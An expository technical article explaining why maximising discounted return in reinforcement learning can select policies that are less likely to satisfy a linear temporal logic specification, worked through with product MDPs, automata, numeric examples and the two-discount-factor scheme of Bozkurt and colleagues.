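# Discount factors and the gap between discounted return and the probability of satisfying an LTL specification

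## What the two objectives measure

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise *discounted return*, which is the sum of the rewards, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step the agent has to wait for it. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in the 1970s, is a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time, for example "the robot returns to its charger again and again and never enters the stairwell". Engineers can write a task as an LTL formula, and the agent should then maximise the probability of satisfying it.

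Maximising discounted return and maximising the probability of satisfying an LTL specification are different problems, and the best behaviour for one can be poor for the other. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) treats each objective as a function that assigns a number to every policy, or rule for choosing actions. The mismatch matters because people usually train agents on LTL tasks by translating the formula into an automaton, combining the automaton with the environment, attaching rewards to the combination and running an off-the-shelf algorithm on it. Whether the learned policy suits the original task then depends on the rewards and the discount factor.

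### A patrol robot and its discounted return

The running task comes from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023). In a version with rooms, a robot must go back and forth between a yellow room and a red room forever and never enter a blue one.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models the robot's world. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions in each state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. For the robot, a state is a cell of the floor plan and the actions are moves in four directions, which can go wrong. In the gridworlds of *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. Each cell also has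 a label listing the facts that hold there: "yellow", "red", "blue" or nothing.

A policy may look at the whole history before it picks an action. A *memoryless* policy looks only at the current state. Once a memoryless policy has settled every choice, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which produces an infinite sequence of states, a *run*. If state s pays reward R(s), the discounted return of the run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

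G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state, and an optimal policy has the highest value at every state.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 each time it completes a lap by visiting yellow and then red, and let γ = 0.99. A policy that completes a lap every ten steps has a return of γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + …, or about 9.5. A policy that takes twenty steps per lap has a return of about 4.5, although it patrols forever just as reliably.

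### The task as a formula

LTL combines facts by means of "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators for time. The two basic ones are "next" (X) and "until" (U). "Eventually p", written F p, means that p holds now or at some later step. "Always p", written G p, means that p never fails. The operators nest. GF p says that at every moment a step with p still lies ahead, so p holds *infinitely often*. FG p says that from some moment on p holds without interruption. The patrol task is

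GF yellow ∧ GF red ∧ G ¬blue.

A run either satisfies this formula or does not. The *satisfaction probability* of a policy is the probability that an infinite run produced by the policy satisfies the formula. The ten-step and twenty-step patrols both have satisfaction probability 1.

A robot receives rewards during training, but it never receives a signal that it has satisfied the specification. A step into the blue room proves failure, but no finite stretch of the run proves success, since a robot that has completed a million laps may still stop after the next one. A finite stretch gives only evidence about satisfaction, as Voloshin and colleagues point out. The lack of a signal is the main reason to look for a substitute objective made of rewards.

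### From the formula to accepting states

Rewards on cells alone cannot express the patrol, because whether a visit to red completes a lap depends on where the robot has been. A *Büchi automaton* can record this history. It is a finite machine that reads the labels of a run one at a time and updates its state after each one. Some of its states are accepting, and the machine accepts a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often.

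A machine with four states can track the patrol. It stays in "waiting for yellow" until it reads "yellow", then moves to "waiting for red". It stays there until it reads "red", then moves to "lap complete", the only accepting state. The next label returns it to one of the two waiting states. The label "blue" sends it from any state to the fourth state, "failed", which it never leaves.

In general, a program translates the formula into an automaton. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) derives translations into several kinds of automaton from a single theorem. Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, extend this line of work to formulas that also refer to the past. In their construction, each automaton state is a formula that records what the rest of the run still has to do. The automaton rewrites this formula each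 time it reads a label. For example, "eventually yellow" becomes "true" if the label contains yellow, and otherwise stays the same. Rewriting alone cannot settle claims about the infinite future, so at some point the automaton guesses which parts of the formula will come true infinitely often and which will hold from now on. The guess simplifies the formula enough for a Büchi condition to check it, and a wrong guess leads to rejection.

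The result is a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* (LDBA). It has an initial part, where it may jump without reading a label, and an accepting part, which contains all the accepting states. It cannot leave the accepting part, where the current state and label determine the next state. The patrol automaton needs no jumps, but the automaton for FG yellow needs one. It stays in its first state until it jumps to an accepting state. The jump represents a guess that the robot will stay in yellow forever, and if the robot then leaves yellow, the run fails permanently.

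Guessing is restricted because, in an arbitrary Büchi automaton, the right guess may depend on random events that have not happened yet. The agent has to guess without seeing them, so its chance of acceptance can fall below the true satisfaction probability. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if the best achievable chance of acceptance never falls below the best achievable satisfaction probability. Suitably built LDBAs qualify. Deterministic Rabin automata avoid guessing altogether but have a more complicated acceptance condition. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses LDBAs instead, partly because Rabin automata can grow doubly exponentially with the formula. This reason applies more to typical sizes than to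 the worst case, since Lidell and Piterman's bound for LDBAs is also doubly exponential.

The *product MDP* runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the robot's position and q is its progress on the task. An ordinary action changes s according to the environment's probabilities, while the label determines the change in q. A jump becomes an extra action that changes q and leaves the robot where it is, so the agent decides when to jump. An *accepting state* of the product is a pair in which q is accepting, and the original task becomes visiting accepting states infinitely often. The product has a larger state space than the environment. In one task from Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot on a grid of twenty cells looks after a sleeping baby and recharges in between. The automaton for this task has 47 states, and the product has 940.

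Memoryless policies suffice in the product MDP. A robot in a corridor between yellow and red cannot patrol with one fixed move per cell, because it has to go left on some visits and right on others. In the product, "corridor, waiting for red" and "corridor, waiting for yellow" are separate states, each with its own move. Bozkurt and colleagues state more generally that a memoryless policy that maximises the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often in the product gives a finite-memory policy that maximises satisfaction probability in the original MDP.

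### Where a run ends up

A memoryless policy on the product MDP induces a Markov chain. A *recurrent class*, also known as a bottom strongly connected component, is a set of states that a run never leaves once inside, and in which every state is reachable from every other. Every state outside these classes is transient, meaning that a run visits it only finitely often. In a finite chain, with probability one, a run enters some recurrent class and then visits every state of that class infinitely often, as *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states.

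A run therefore satisfies the formula if the class it ends in contains an accepting state, because it visits that state infinitely often. If the class contains none, the run eventually stops visiting accepting states and does not satisfy the formula. So the satisfaction probability is the probability of ending in a class with an accepting state. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) uses the same equality, with Rabin automata, to estimate LTL probabilities by simulation.

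Suppose the robot has a 0.2 chance of sliding into the blue room on its way to the patrol route and none afterwards. Its satisfaction probability is 0.8, however many steps it takes to reach the route or complete a lap. The extra steps in a detour therefore don't lower this probability. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' gridworlds, the shortest way to a safe cell carries a 0.2 chance of entering an unsafe one, and the policy with the highest satisfaction probability takes a longer path and arrives safely with probability one. But if each lap brings even a 0.001 chance of sliding into blue, the patrol loop is not a recurrent class. The robot then completes a thousand laps with probability about 0.37 and patrols forever with probability zero.

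A recurrent class is defined for a particular policy. The corresponding notion for the MDP itself is an *end component*: a set of states, with a selection of actions in each, such that those actions never lead out of the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of states in which the system can remain forever. By a 1997 theorem of de Alfaro, restated in *Revelations* (2024), under any policy the states and actions that recur forever form an end component with probability one. Conversely, from any state of an end component, some policy makes exactly that component recur with probability one.

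The best achievable satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting state, which is how Kazemi and colleagues describe computing it when the MDP is known. The only unavoidable risk is failing to reach such a component. Reaching one doesn't guarantee satisfaction, however, because it can contain a smaller end component with no accepting state, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) points out. A robot that has safely reached the patrol route still fails if it stays in the yellow room forever.

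### The first 1/(1 − γ) steps

Satisfaction probability depends on the infinite tail of a run, whereas discounted return puts most of its weight near the start, because the weights γ^k fall geometrically. The first H steps carry a share 1 − γ^H of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 percent and the first 500 carry more than 99 percent.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the *effective horizon* for a tolerance η as the smallest H for which the steps from H onwards carry at most a fraction η of the total weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the return is scaled to the same range, rewards from step H onwards can change the return by at most η. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. The horizon is at most about 1/(1 − γ) times the logarithm of 1/η. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses a cut-off of this form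 to replace an infinite problem with a finite one. The logarithm grows slowly as η shrinks, so the horizon depends mainly on 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. If the robot starts its patrol 100 steps late, its return at γ = 0.99 falls by 63 percent, but its probability of satisfying the specification does not change.

### Discounting as random stopping

The discount factor can also be read as the probability that a run continues after each step, which makes the comparison with probabilities more direct. If rewards are undiscounted but the run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever the agent does, then the run is still going at step k with probability γ^k. The reward at step k therefore adds γ^k times its size to the expected total, and the sum over all steps is exactly the expected discounted return. *Examining average and discounted reward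 optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives this identity, taken from Puterman's 1994 textbook. Ending runs this way is equivalent to adding a dead state that gives no reward and that every action reaches with probability 1 − γ. A run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, the same quantity that sets the effective horizon.

Real lifetimes imply discount factors very close to one. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with one step per hour and a 70 percent chance of lasting twenty years. Twenty years is 175,200 steps, so γ^175,200 = 0.7 and γ ≈ 0.999998. With the patrol example's discount factor of 0.99, the same process would last 100 hours on average.

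Suppose a task ends at step T, where the agent earns 1 if it has succeeded and nothing otherwise. If we interpret discounting as a random chance of stopping at each step, the expected discounted return is the probability that the agent finishes successfully before the random stop. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that, if every episode ends within H steps, this return is at most the success probability and at least γ^H times it. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time can have a return between 0.33 and 0.9, depending on how quickly it finishes.

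The patrol has no deadline H, and the lower bound goes to zero as H grows. For any γ below one, the random stop eventually happens with probability one, so the robot completes only finitely many laps and no policy satisfies the formula in the stopped process. Discounted return measures the expected number of laps before the stop, which is 9.5 for the ten-step patrol and 4.5 for the twenty-step one. A fast patrol that sometimes ends in the blue room can therefore have a higher return than a slow, safe one.

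The chance of stopping can differ between states. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant γ can misrepresent a process whose termination depends on the state or the action, and Alur and colleagues allow a separate factor γ(s) for each state. The reward at step i then has weight γ(s₀)γ(s₁)⋯γ(s_{i−1}), the probability that the run reaches step i without stopping. In a product MDP, the obvious choice is to use one factor, γ_B, when the agent leaves an accepting state and another, γ, when it leaves any other state. Ordinary discounting is the case γ = γ_B, where every step has the same chance of stopping.

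## Three ways ordinary discounting picks the wrong policy

The simplest way to turn a product MDP into a reinforcement learning problem is to give a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and 0 elsewhere, with the same discount factor γ at every step. Discounted return then measures how soon and how often the agent visits accepting states, but satisfaction probability depends on neither. A policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula can therefore earn a higher return if it reaches an accepting state sooner, visits accepting states more often, or collects many visits before it fails. Raising γ corrects the preference for early arrival and the preference for visits before a failure, but it strengthens the preference for frequent visits.

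Placing the rewards on product states removes one kind of error. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017), an agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a wall. A collision route passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal, so it never satisfies the task. A slippery route reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. If p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent correctly choose the slippery route, but if p = 0.3, no penalty makes it choose that route.

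This happens because a stuck agent is penalized at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 5 penalties after discounting. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 5r = 1.5r on the slippery route and r on the collision route, so a larger r only widens the gap. A suitable penalty exists only if the slip probability p is below 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 no penalty works when p is 2 percent. As Littman and colleagues explain, the reward in this set-up cannot depend on whether the agent has already hit something. The product MDP adds this memory, so a collision and a slip both lead to a failed state with zero reward, and the slippery route has the higher value for every γ between 0 and 1. The examples below already use the product MDP, so extra memory does not help with them.

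### A certain route that takes longer

In the delay example, a risky route reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise ends in a trap, while a certain route reaches the goal 10 steps later. The agent earns 1 when it first reaches the goal. If the risky route takes k steps, the two values are

risky: pγ^k  certain: γ^(k+10)

The common factor γ^k cancels, and the agent prefers the risky route when p > γ^10.

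For p = 0.9, the agent prefers the certain route only if γ exceeds 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.9895. A discount factor of 0.99 is barely high enough, since 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904. At γ = 0.9, γ^10 is about 0.35, so the agent would take a route that fails almost two times in three to save ten steps. If discounting is read as random stopping, γ^10 is the probability that the run survives the ten extra steps, so the agent accepts a real risk of the trap to avoid a risk of stopping that exists only in the discounting.

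The result also holds when the agent receives the reward repeatedly. If the goal is an accepting state that the agent revisits at every later step, both values are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so their order does not change.

A high enough γ always fixes the problem here. For a delay of d steps, the condition is γ > p^(1/d), so 1 − γ must be smaller than roughly (1 − p)/d. When the risk is small and the detour is long, γ must be very close to one. With p = 0.99 and d = 100, it must exceed about 0.9999. Raising γ works because the agent can collect the reward only once, so each policy's discounted return approaches its satisfaction probability, here p or 1, as γ approaches one.

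In a deterministic environment, the agent does not need a large γ. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train a backup controller that brings a system, such as a quadrotor, into a small region where a simpler controller can keep it safe. The backup controller receives a reward of 1 when it first arrives there safely. Its value is γ^N if it arrives safely after N steps, and 0 if it first enters an unsafe state or never arrives. Since γ^N is positive, any γ between 0 and 1 gives policies that succeed a higher value than policies that fail. Yun and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy arrives in the fewest possible steps. This preference for speed cannot lower the satisfaction probability, because it only affects the choice among policies that succeed. It is useful here because the backup controller has to arrive within a fixed time.

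### A loop with more frequent visits

Voloshin and colleagues use the frequency example to argue against ordinary discounting. Action A surely leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every 2 steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits every step, and otherwise to a trap. Both actions take one step to get there, so we can start the clock at that moment:

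A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

B: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ)

Because 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher value exactly when α > 1/(1 + γ). With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, A has a value of about 50.3 and B has a value of 60. The agent therefore takes B and satisfies the formula with probability 0.6, although A would satisfy it with certainty. Randomising does not help, because the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the two values, so the agent still does best by always choosing B.

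Raising γ makes this worse. B is worth α(1 + γ) times as much as A, and this ratio grows with γ. For α = 0.6, the agent chooses correctly at γ = 0.5, where A is worth 1.33 and B is worth 1.2, but it chooses B at every γ above 2/3. As γ approaches one, (1 − γ) times the return approaches the average reward per step, which is 1/2 for A and α for B. A discount factor close to one therefore removes the advantage of visiting early but not that of visiting often.

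Voloshin and colleagues write that the agent takes B "for any γ" once α lies between 1/2 and 1. But their own formula puts the threshold for α at 1/(1 + γ), which is above 1/2 for every γ below one. The formula supports two slightly weaker claims. For each α between 1/2 and 1, the agent errs at every γ close enough to one, and for each γ between 0 and 1, some α makes the agent err. The original claim would be correct if A reached its first accepting state one step later than B, since the threshold would then be γ/(1 + γ), which is always below 1/2. The error hardly matters for their argument, because people rarely train agents on long tasks with discount factors below 2/3.

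*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gave an example with the same structure five years earlier. An agent on a small grid must keep visiting green cells and never enter a blue one. One action guarantees this, and another succeeds only with probability p. When p exceeds 1/2, the second action earns more reward per step on average, and an agent with γ close to one chooses it.

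Hahn and colleagues also compare a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 chance of making progress at every step and otherwise never makes any. The slower policy is better for the specification, but at γ = 0.99 ordinary discounting values it at about 10.5 and the riskier one at 50. The patrol robot faces a similar choice. If it reaches the ten-step patrol only half the time and otherwise slides into the blue room, that route still has a value of about 4.7, compared with 4.5 for a twenty-step patrol that never fails.

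### A loop that eventually fails

A policy can also earn a high return from visits that lead nowhere. Hahn and colleagues test their method on a model with two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a component that has none. The other offers no accepting transition until its end, where the agent enters an accepting component. Suppose that each chain takes 20 steps, that nothing is random, and that the accepting component pays 1 at every step. Apart from a common factor, the values are

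early visits: (1 − γ^20)/(1 − γ)  late visits: γ^20/(1 − γ)

The agent chooses the satisfying chain only if γ^20 > 1/2, which requires γ to exceed about 0.966. With a smaller γ, it chooses a policy that is certain to fail, even though the system is deterministic. The result of Yun and colleagues for reaching a goal once therefore does not extend to visiting accepting states infinitely often.

In the failing-loop example, the failure comes at random. The loop visits an accepting state at every step, and at each step the agent falls into a trap with probability ε. The agent is still in the loop after k steps with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the reward at step k adds γ^k(1 − ε)^k to the expected return. The alternative is a certain loop that visits an accepting state every m steps. Summing both series gives

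failing loop: 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))  certain loop: 1/(1 − γ^m)

The values are equal when γ(1 − ε) = γ^m, or γ^(m−1) = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01 and m = 10, this happens at γ ≈ 0.9989.

Below this value the agent prefers the failing loop. At γ = 0.99, for example, the failing loop has a discounted return of about 50.3, compared with about 10.5 for the certain loop. The probability of staying in the failing loop forever is zero, so the agent rejects a policy with satisfaction probability 1 in favour of one with satisfaction probability 0. This is worse than the frequency example, where the wrong action still succeeds 60 percent of the time. The mistake would also be easy to miss in testing, because the failing loop avoids the trap with probability 0.6 in a 50-step episode and, when it does, visits accepting states ten times as often as the certain loop.

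Raising γ does help here, because the failing loop's return is bounded. Without discounting, the agent in that loop would make 1/ε = 100 visits on average before falling into the trap, while the value of the certain loop grows without limit as γ approaches one. At γ = 0.999, the certain loop is worth about 100.5 and the failing loop about 91.

The required γ depends on ε. For small ε, the crossing point is at about 1 − γ = ε/(m − 1), so a trap ten times less likely requires a γ ten times closer to one. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10, the agent needs γ above 0.9998. No fixed γ is high enough for every ε, which becomes a serious problem once the agent has to learn the probabilities.

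The table below compares the certain policy's value with its rival's in each example, for p = 0.9, α = 0.6, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The delay values omit the common factor γ^k.

| γ | Delay: certain vs risky | Frequency: A vs B | Failing loop: certain vs failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 vs 0.9 | 1.33 vs 1.20 | 1.00 vs 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 vs 0.9 | 5.26 vs 6.00 | 1.54 vs 9.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 vs 0.9 | 50.3 vs 60.0 | 10.5 vs 50.3 |
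| 0.999 | 0.990 vs 0.9 | 500 vs 600 | 100.5 vs 91.0 |

With these numbers, the agent gets the delay example right only if γ is above 0.9895, and the frequency example only if γ is at most 2/3. If chance decides at the start which of the two choices the agent faces, no discount factor gives a policy that is right in both cases.

### What the earlier guarantees prove

Two earlier papers prove that ordinary discounting works if γ is close enough to one. The frequency example seems to contradict both, since raising γ there makes the agent pick the wrong policy.

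The theorem in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) states that if some memoryless policy on the product MDP satisfies the formula, then there is a value γ* such that maximising discounted return with any γ above γ* yields a policy that satisfies it. The paper defines "satisfies" as having a satisfaction probability greater than zero. In the frequency example, B meets this definition for every α above zero, so choosing B does not contradict the theorem.

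Oura and colleagues use an automaton with several accepting sets, for example one for yellow and one for red, and the agent has to visit each set infinitely often. They add one bit of memory per set, which switches on when the agent visits that set. All the bits reset once the agent has visited every set. The agent receives a reward only for visiting a set whose bit is off. If it keeps returning to yellow but never visits red, the bits never reset, and it receives nothing after the first visit to yellow. A policy with satisfaction probability zero therefore collects rewards only before the run enters a recurrent class.

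The rest of the proof uses the same argument as the failing-loop example. In a finite Markov chain, the expected number of steps in transient states is finite, so the return of a policy that never satisfies the formula stays below some bound for every γ. A policy with a positive satisfaction probability has some chance of reaching a recurrent class that yields reward forever, so its return grows without limit as γ approaches one and eventually exceeds the bound. In the failing-loop example with ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is 100 visits, and the certain loop's return passes it at γ ≈ 0.9990, slightly above the exact crossing point of 0.9989.

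This argument rules out only policies that are sure to fail. Suppose A's loop takes 100 steps instead of 2. For γ close enough to one, the agent then prefers B whenever α exceeds 1/100. It could give up certain success for a 2 percent chance, and its policy would still count as satisfying the formula. Oura and colleagues leave maximising the satisfaction probability to future work. Their theorem also gives no value for γ*, which depends on the environment. In their experiment, a robot moving between eight rooms and a corridor learned a satisfying policy with γ = 0.95, but they chose this value themselves and did not derive it from the theorem.

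The other guarantee comes from Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set of states. A run passes if, for some pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. The agent trains on one pair at a time, with a positive reward in the good set and a penalty in the bad set. According to their theorem, if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, the agent will find such a policy for at least one pair, given a large enough penalty and γ close enough to one. The same reading cannot make this guarantee correct, because they define satisfaction to mean that the runs violating the formula have total probability zero.

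The frequency example is a counterexample to this theorem when the task is "visit green infinitely often" and the trap is a hole from which the agent cannot reach green. The automaton needs only one pair. Its good set records visits to green and its bad set is empty, so there is no penalty to adjust. A satisfies the formula with probability one, but for any α between 1/2 and 1, the agent chooses B whenever γ is close enough to one. Hahn and colleagues used their version of the example to identify this flaw.

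A penalty can help if the formula forbids the trap. Suppose the trap is a blue cell and the task includes "never blue". The automaton then has a failed state, which can belong to the bad set. With α = 0.6, a penalty of a quarter of the reward at each step in the failed state is enough to make the agent choose A at every γ below one. If the trap is a hole that is not in the formula, the automaton stays in the state "waiting for green". That state cannot belong to the bad set, because A's loop also passes through it every round. In one case study, Sadigh and colleagues trained an agent to patrol two regions of a five-by-five grid and avoid a third, with γ = 0.98 and a penalty as large as the reward. The agent learned a satisfying policy, but the task explicitly forbade the third region, so a penalty could help.

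The proof by Sadigh and colleagues can fail when the environment contains a trap. They suppose that a discount-optimal policy has a recurrent class with no good state, and they pick a state s in that class, where the policy's value is at most zero. They then argue that the policy that satisfies the formula has a positive value at s, which would contradict optimality. But that policy only has to succeed from the initial state, and it may never visit s. If s is a trap, every policy has a value of at most zero there, so there is no contradiction.

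The argument does hold if the agent can reach an accepting state from every state of the product MDP. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit and no penalties, any γ between 0 and 1 then works. An optimal policy cannot have a non-accepting recurrent class, because its value there would be zero, and heading for an accepting state would give a positive return. So with probability one, a run of the optimal policy ends in a recurrent class that contains an accepting state. This is why each of the examples above needs a trap.

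However, few LTL tasks meet this condition. If the formula contains a "never" clause that the agent can violate, the automaton has a failed state that the agent can enter but cannot leave. An LDBA can create a trap even in a harmless environment, because the agent cannot undo a wrong jump.

Hahn and colleagues found a separate flaw in the theorem that arises when the automaton has several pairs. An agent on a two-by-two grid has to settle forever in either of two safe cells and avoid a bad one. It can rest or move. A move takes it to the neighbouring cell in its row with probability p and to the one in its column with probability 1 − p. Moving once and then resting always succeeds, since both neighbours of the starting cell are safe. But the reward for each pair is given in only one of the two safe cells, so an agent that lands in the other moves again and may end up in the bad cell. The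 resulting policies succeed with probability 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other, which is 2/3 for both when p = 1/2.

Büchi automata avoid this flaw because they have no pairs to choose between, but the problem of visit frequency remains. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that when the product contains non-accepting components, the first reward scheme built on LDBAs can also miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability one. Their method keeps the rewards on accepting states but uses one discount factor for those states and another for the rest.

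## Two discount factors: one for accepting states, one for the rest

Under ordinary discounting, an agent loses return on every step it spends between accepting states. Bozkurt and colleagues make those steps almost free. In their two-discount scheme, an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is much closer to one than γ_B. If G is the return from the current state and G′ is the return from the next one, then

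accepting state: G = 1 − γ_B + γ_B G′

any other state: G = γG′

Suppose a run stops with probability 1 − γ_B each time it is in an accepting state and with probability 1 − γ each time it is in any other state. A policy's expected return, as defined above, is then the probability that its run stops in an accepting state. A run that visits accepting states forever will probably stop in one of them, because it is much less likely to stop at each step elsewhere. A run that visits only a few accepting states will probably pass through them without stopping and later stop in a non-accepting state.

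Hahn and colleagues had already used random stops at accepting states to turn the Büchi condition into a problem of reaching a terminal state. Bozkurt and colleagues add the discount at the other states because Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values, can converge to wrong values without it. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) notes that their reward has become a common choice for Büchi conditions.

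### Why the value approaches the satisfaction probability

The main theorem concerns a fixed memoryless policy on the product MDP. It lets both discount factors approach one, with γ approaching faster, so that

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

The policy's value at every state then tends to the probability of satisfying the specification from that state. One suitable choice is γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ). For example, if 1 − γ is 0.0001, then 1 − γ_B is 0.01 and the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) is also 0.01.

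The theorem includes only the ratio condition, but the proof also relies on γ_B approaching one. If γ_B stayed at 0.99 while γ approached one, the ratio would still tend to zero, but a run that fails after many accepting visits would keep a substantial return.

The proof begins by showing that every return lies between 0 and 1. No reward is negative, so the return is at least 0. Replacing γ by 1 never lowers the return, and a run with b accepting visits then has return 1 − γ_B^b, which is at most 1. The two equations for G also show that adding non-accepting steps to the start of a run never raises its return.

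The next step is a lower bound for an accepting state inside a recurrent class. The run comes back to this state with probability one. Let n be the average number of steps it spends in other states before it comes back. In the worst case, all of these states are non-accepting, and each costs a factor γ. The number of steps varies from round to round, but γ^x is a convex function of x, so its average is at least γ^n (Jensen's inequality). The value v of the accepting state therefore satisfies

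v ≥ 1 − γ_B + γ_B γ^n v,

and solving for v gives

v ≥ (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ^n).

Since γ^n is at least 1 − n(1 − γ), this bound is at least

1/(1 + nγ_B(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)).

The ratio from the theorem appears in the denominator. As it tends to zero, the value tends to 1, whatever the size of n.

A successful run must first reach an accepting state in a recurrent class. If this takes m steps on average, then by Jensen's inequality the delay multiplies the return by at least γ^m on average. A policy with satisfaction probability P therefore has a value of at least P times γ^m times the smallest value of any such state.

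A failing run may also earn rewards before it enters a recurrent class without accepting states. Suppose it takes m′ steps on average to get there. It can make at most one accepting visit per step, so its expected return is at most 1 − γ_B^m′. A successful run earns at most 1. Together, these bounds give

Pγ^m(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγ^n) ≤ value ≤ P + (1 − P)(1 − γ_B^m′),

where n now belongs to the accepting state with the longest average round. The numbers m, m′ and n are finite and depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the discount factors. Both sides therefore tend to P.

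Bozkurt and colleagues then extend the result from one policy to the choice between policies. A finite product MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a smallest positive gap d between their satisfaction probabilities. Once every policy's value is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, a policy with a higher satisfaction probability also has a higher value. So for every γ above some threshold γ′ < 1, maximising return also maximises satisfaction probability. The argument does not determine the value of γ′, which depends on the environment.

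### What each discount factor controls

The inequality shows how to choose γ_B and γ. Failing runs receive too much return unless 1 − γ_B is small compared with 1/m′. A late start reduces the return too much unless 1 − γ is small compared with 1/m, and long gaps between accepting visits do the same unless 1 − γ is small compared with (1 − γ_B)/n. Raising γ_B alone lowers the return of failing runs but makes long gaps reduce the return more, so γ must also move closer to one.

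The frequency example shows why the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) must tend to zero. Action A visits an accepting state every 2 steps, so n = 1 and its value is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγ). If the ratio tends to a constant c instead, this value tends to 1/(1 + c). Action B visits an accepting state at every step if it succeeds, so its value is α whatever the discount factors. With γ = γ_B, the ratio is always 1 and A's value tends to 1/2, so the error of ordinary discounting reappears.

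With a small constant ratio, the agent still makes the same error in other environments. When c = 0.1, A's value tends to 0.91, and the agent chooses correctly for α = 0.6. But a loop that the agent can reach with certainty, with 9 non-accepting steps between accepting visits, has a value of about 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53, so the agent would still choose a 60 percent chance of a faster loop over it.

### The three examples with the authors' settings

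Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments, so the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) is 0.001. The table compares these settings with ordinary discounting at each of the two values. All columns use the reward 1 − γ_B, which puts ordinary discounted return on the same scale from 0 to 1. The certain loop visits an accepting state every 10 steps, and the delay values again omit the common factor γ^k.

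| Policy | Satisfaction probability | γ = γ_B = 0.99 | γ = γ_B = 0.99999 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: certain route | 1 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Delay: risky route, p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Frequency: action A | 1 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| Frequency: action B, α = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Certain loop | 1 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.991 |
| Failing loop, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.001 | 0.503 |

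With the two-discount scheme, the agent makes the right choice in all three examples. In the delay example, it would accept a detour of about 10,500 steps to avoid a 10 percent risk. In the frequency example, it would choose B only if α exceeded 0.999.

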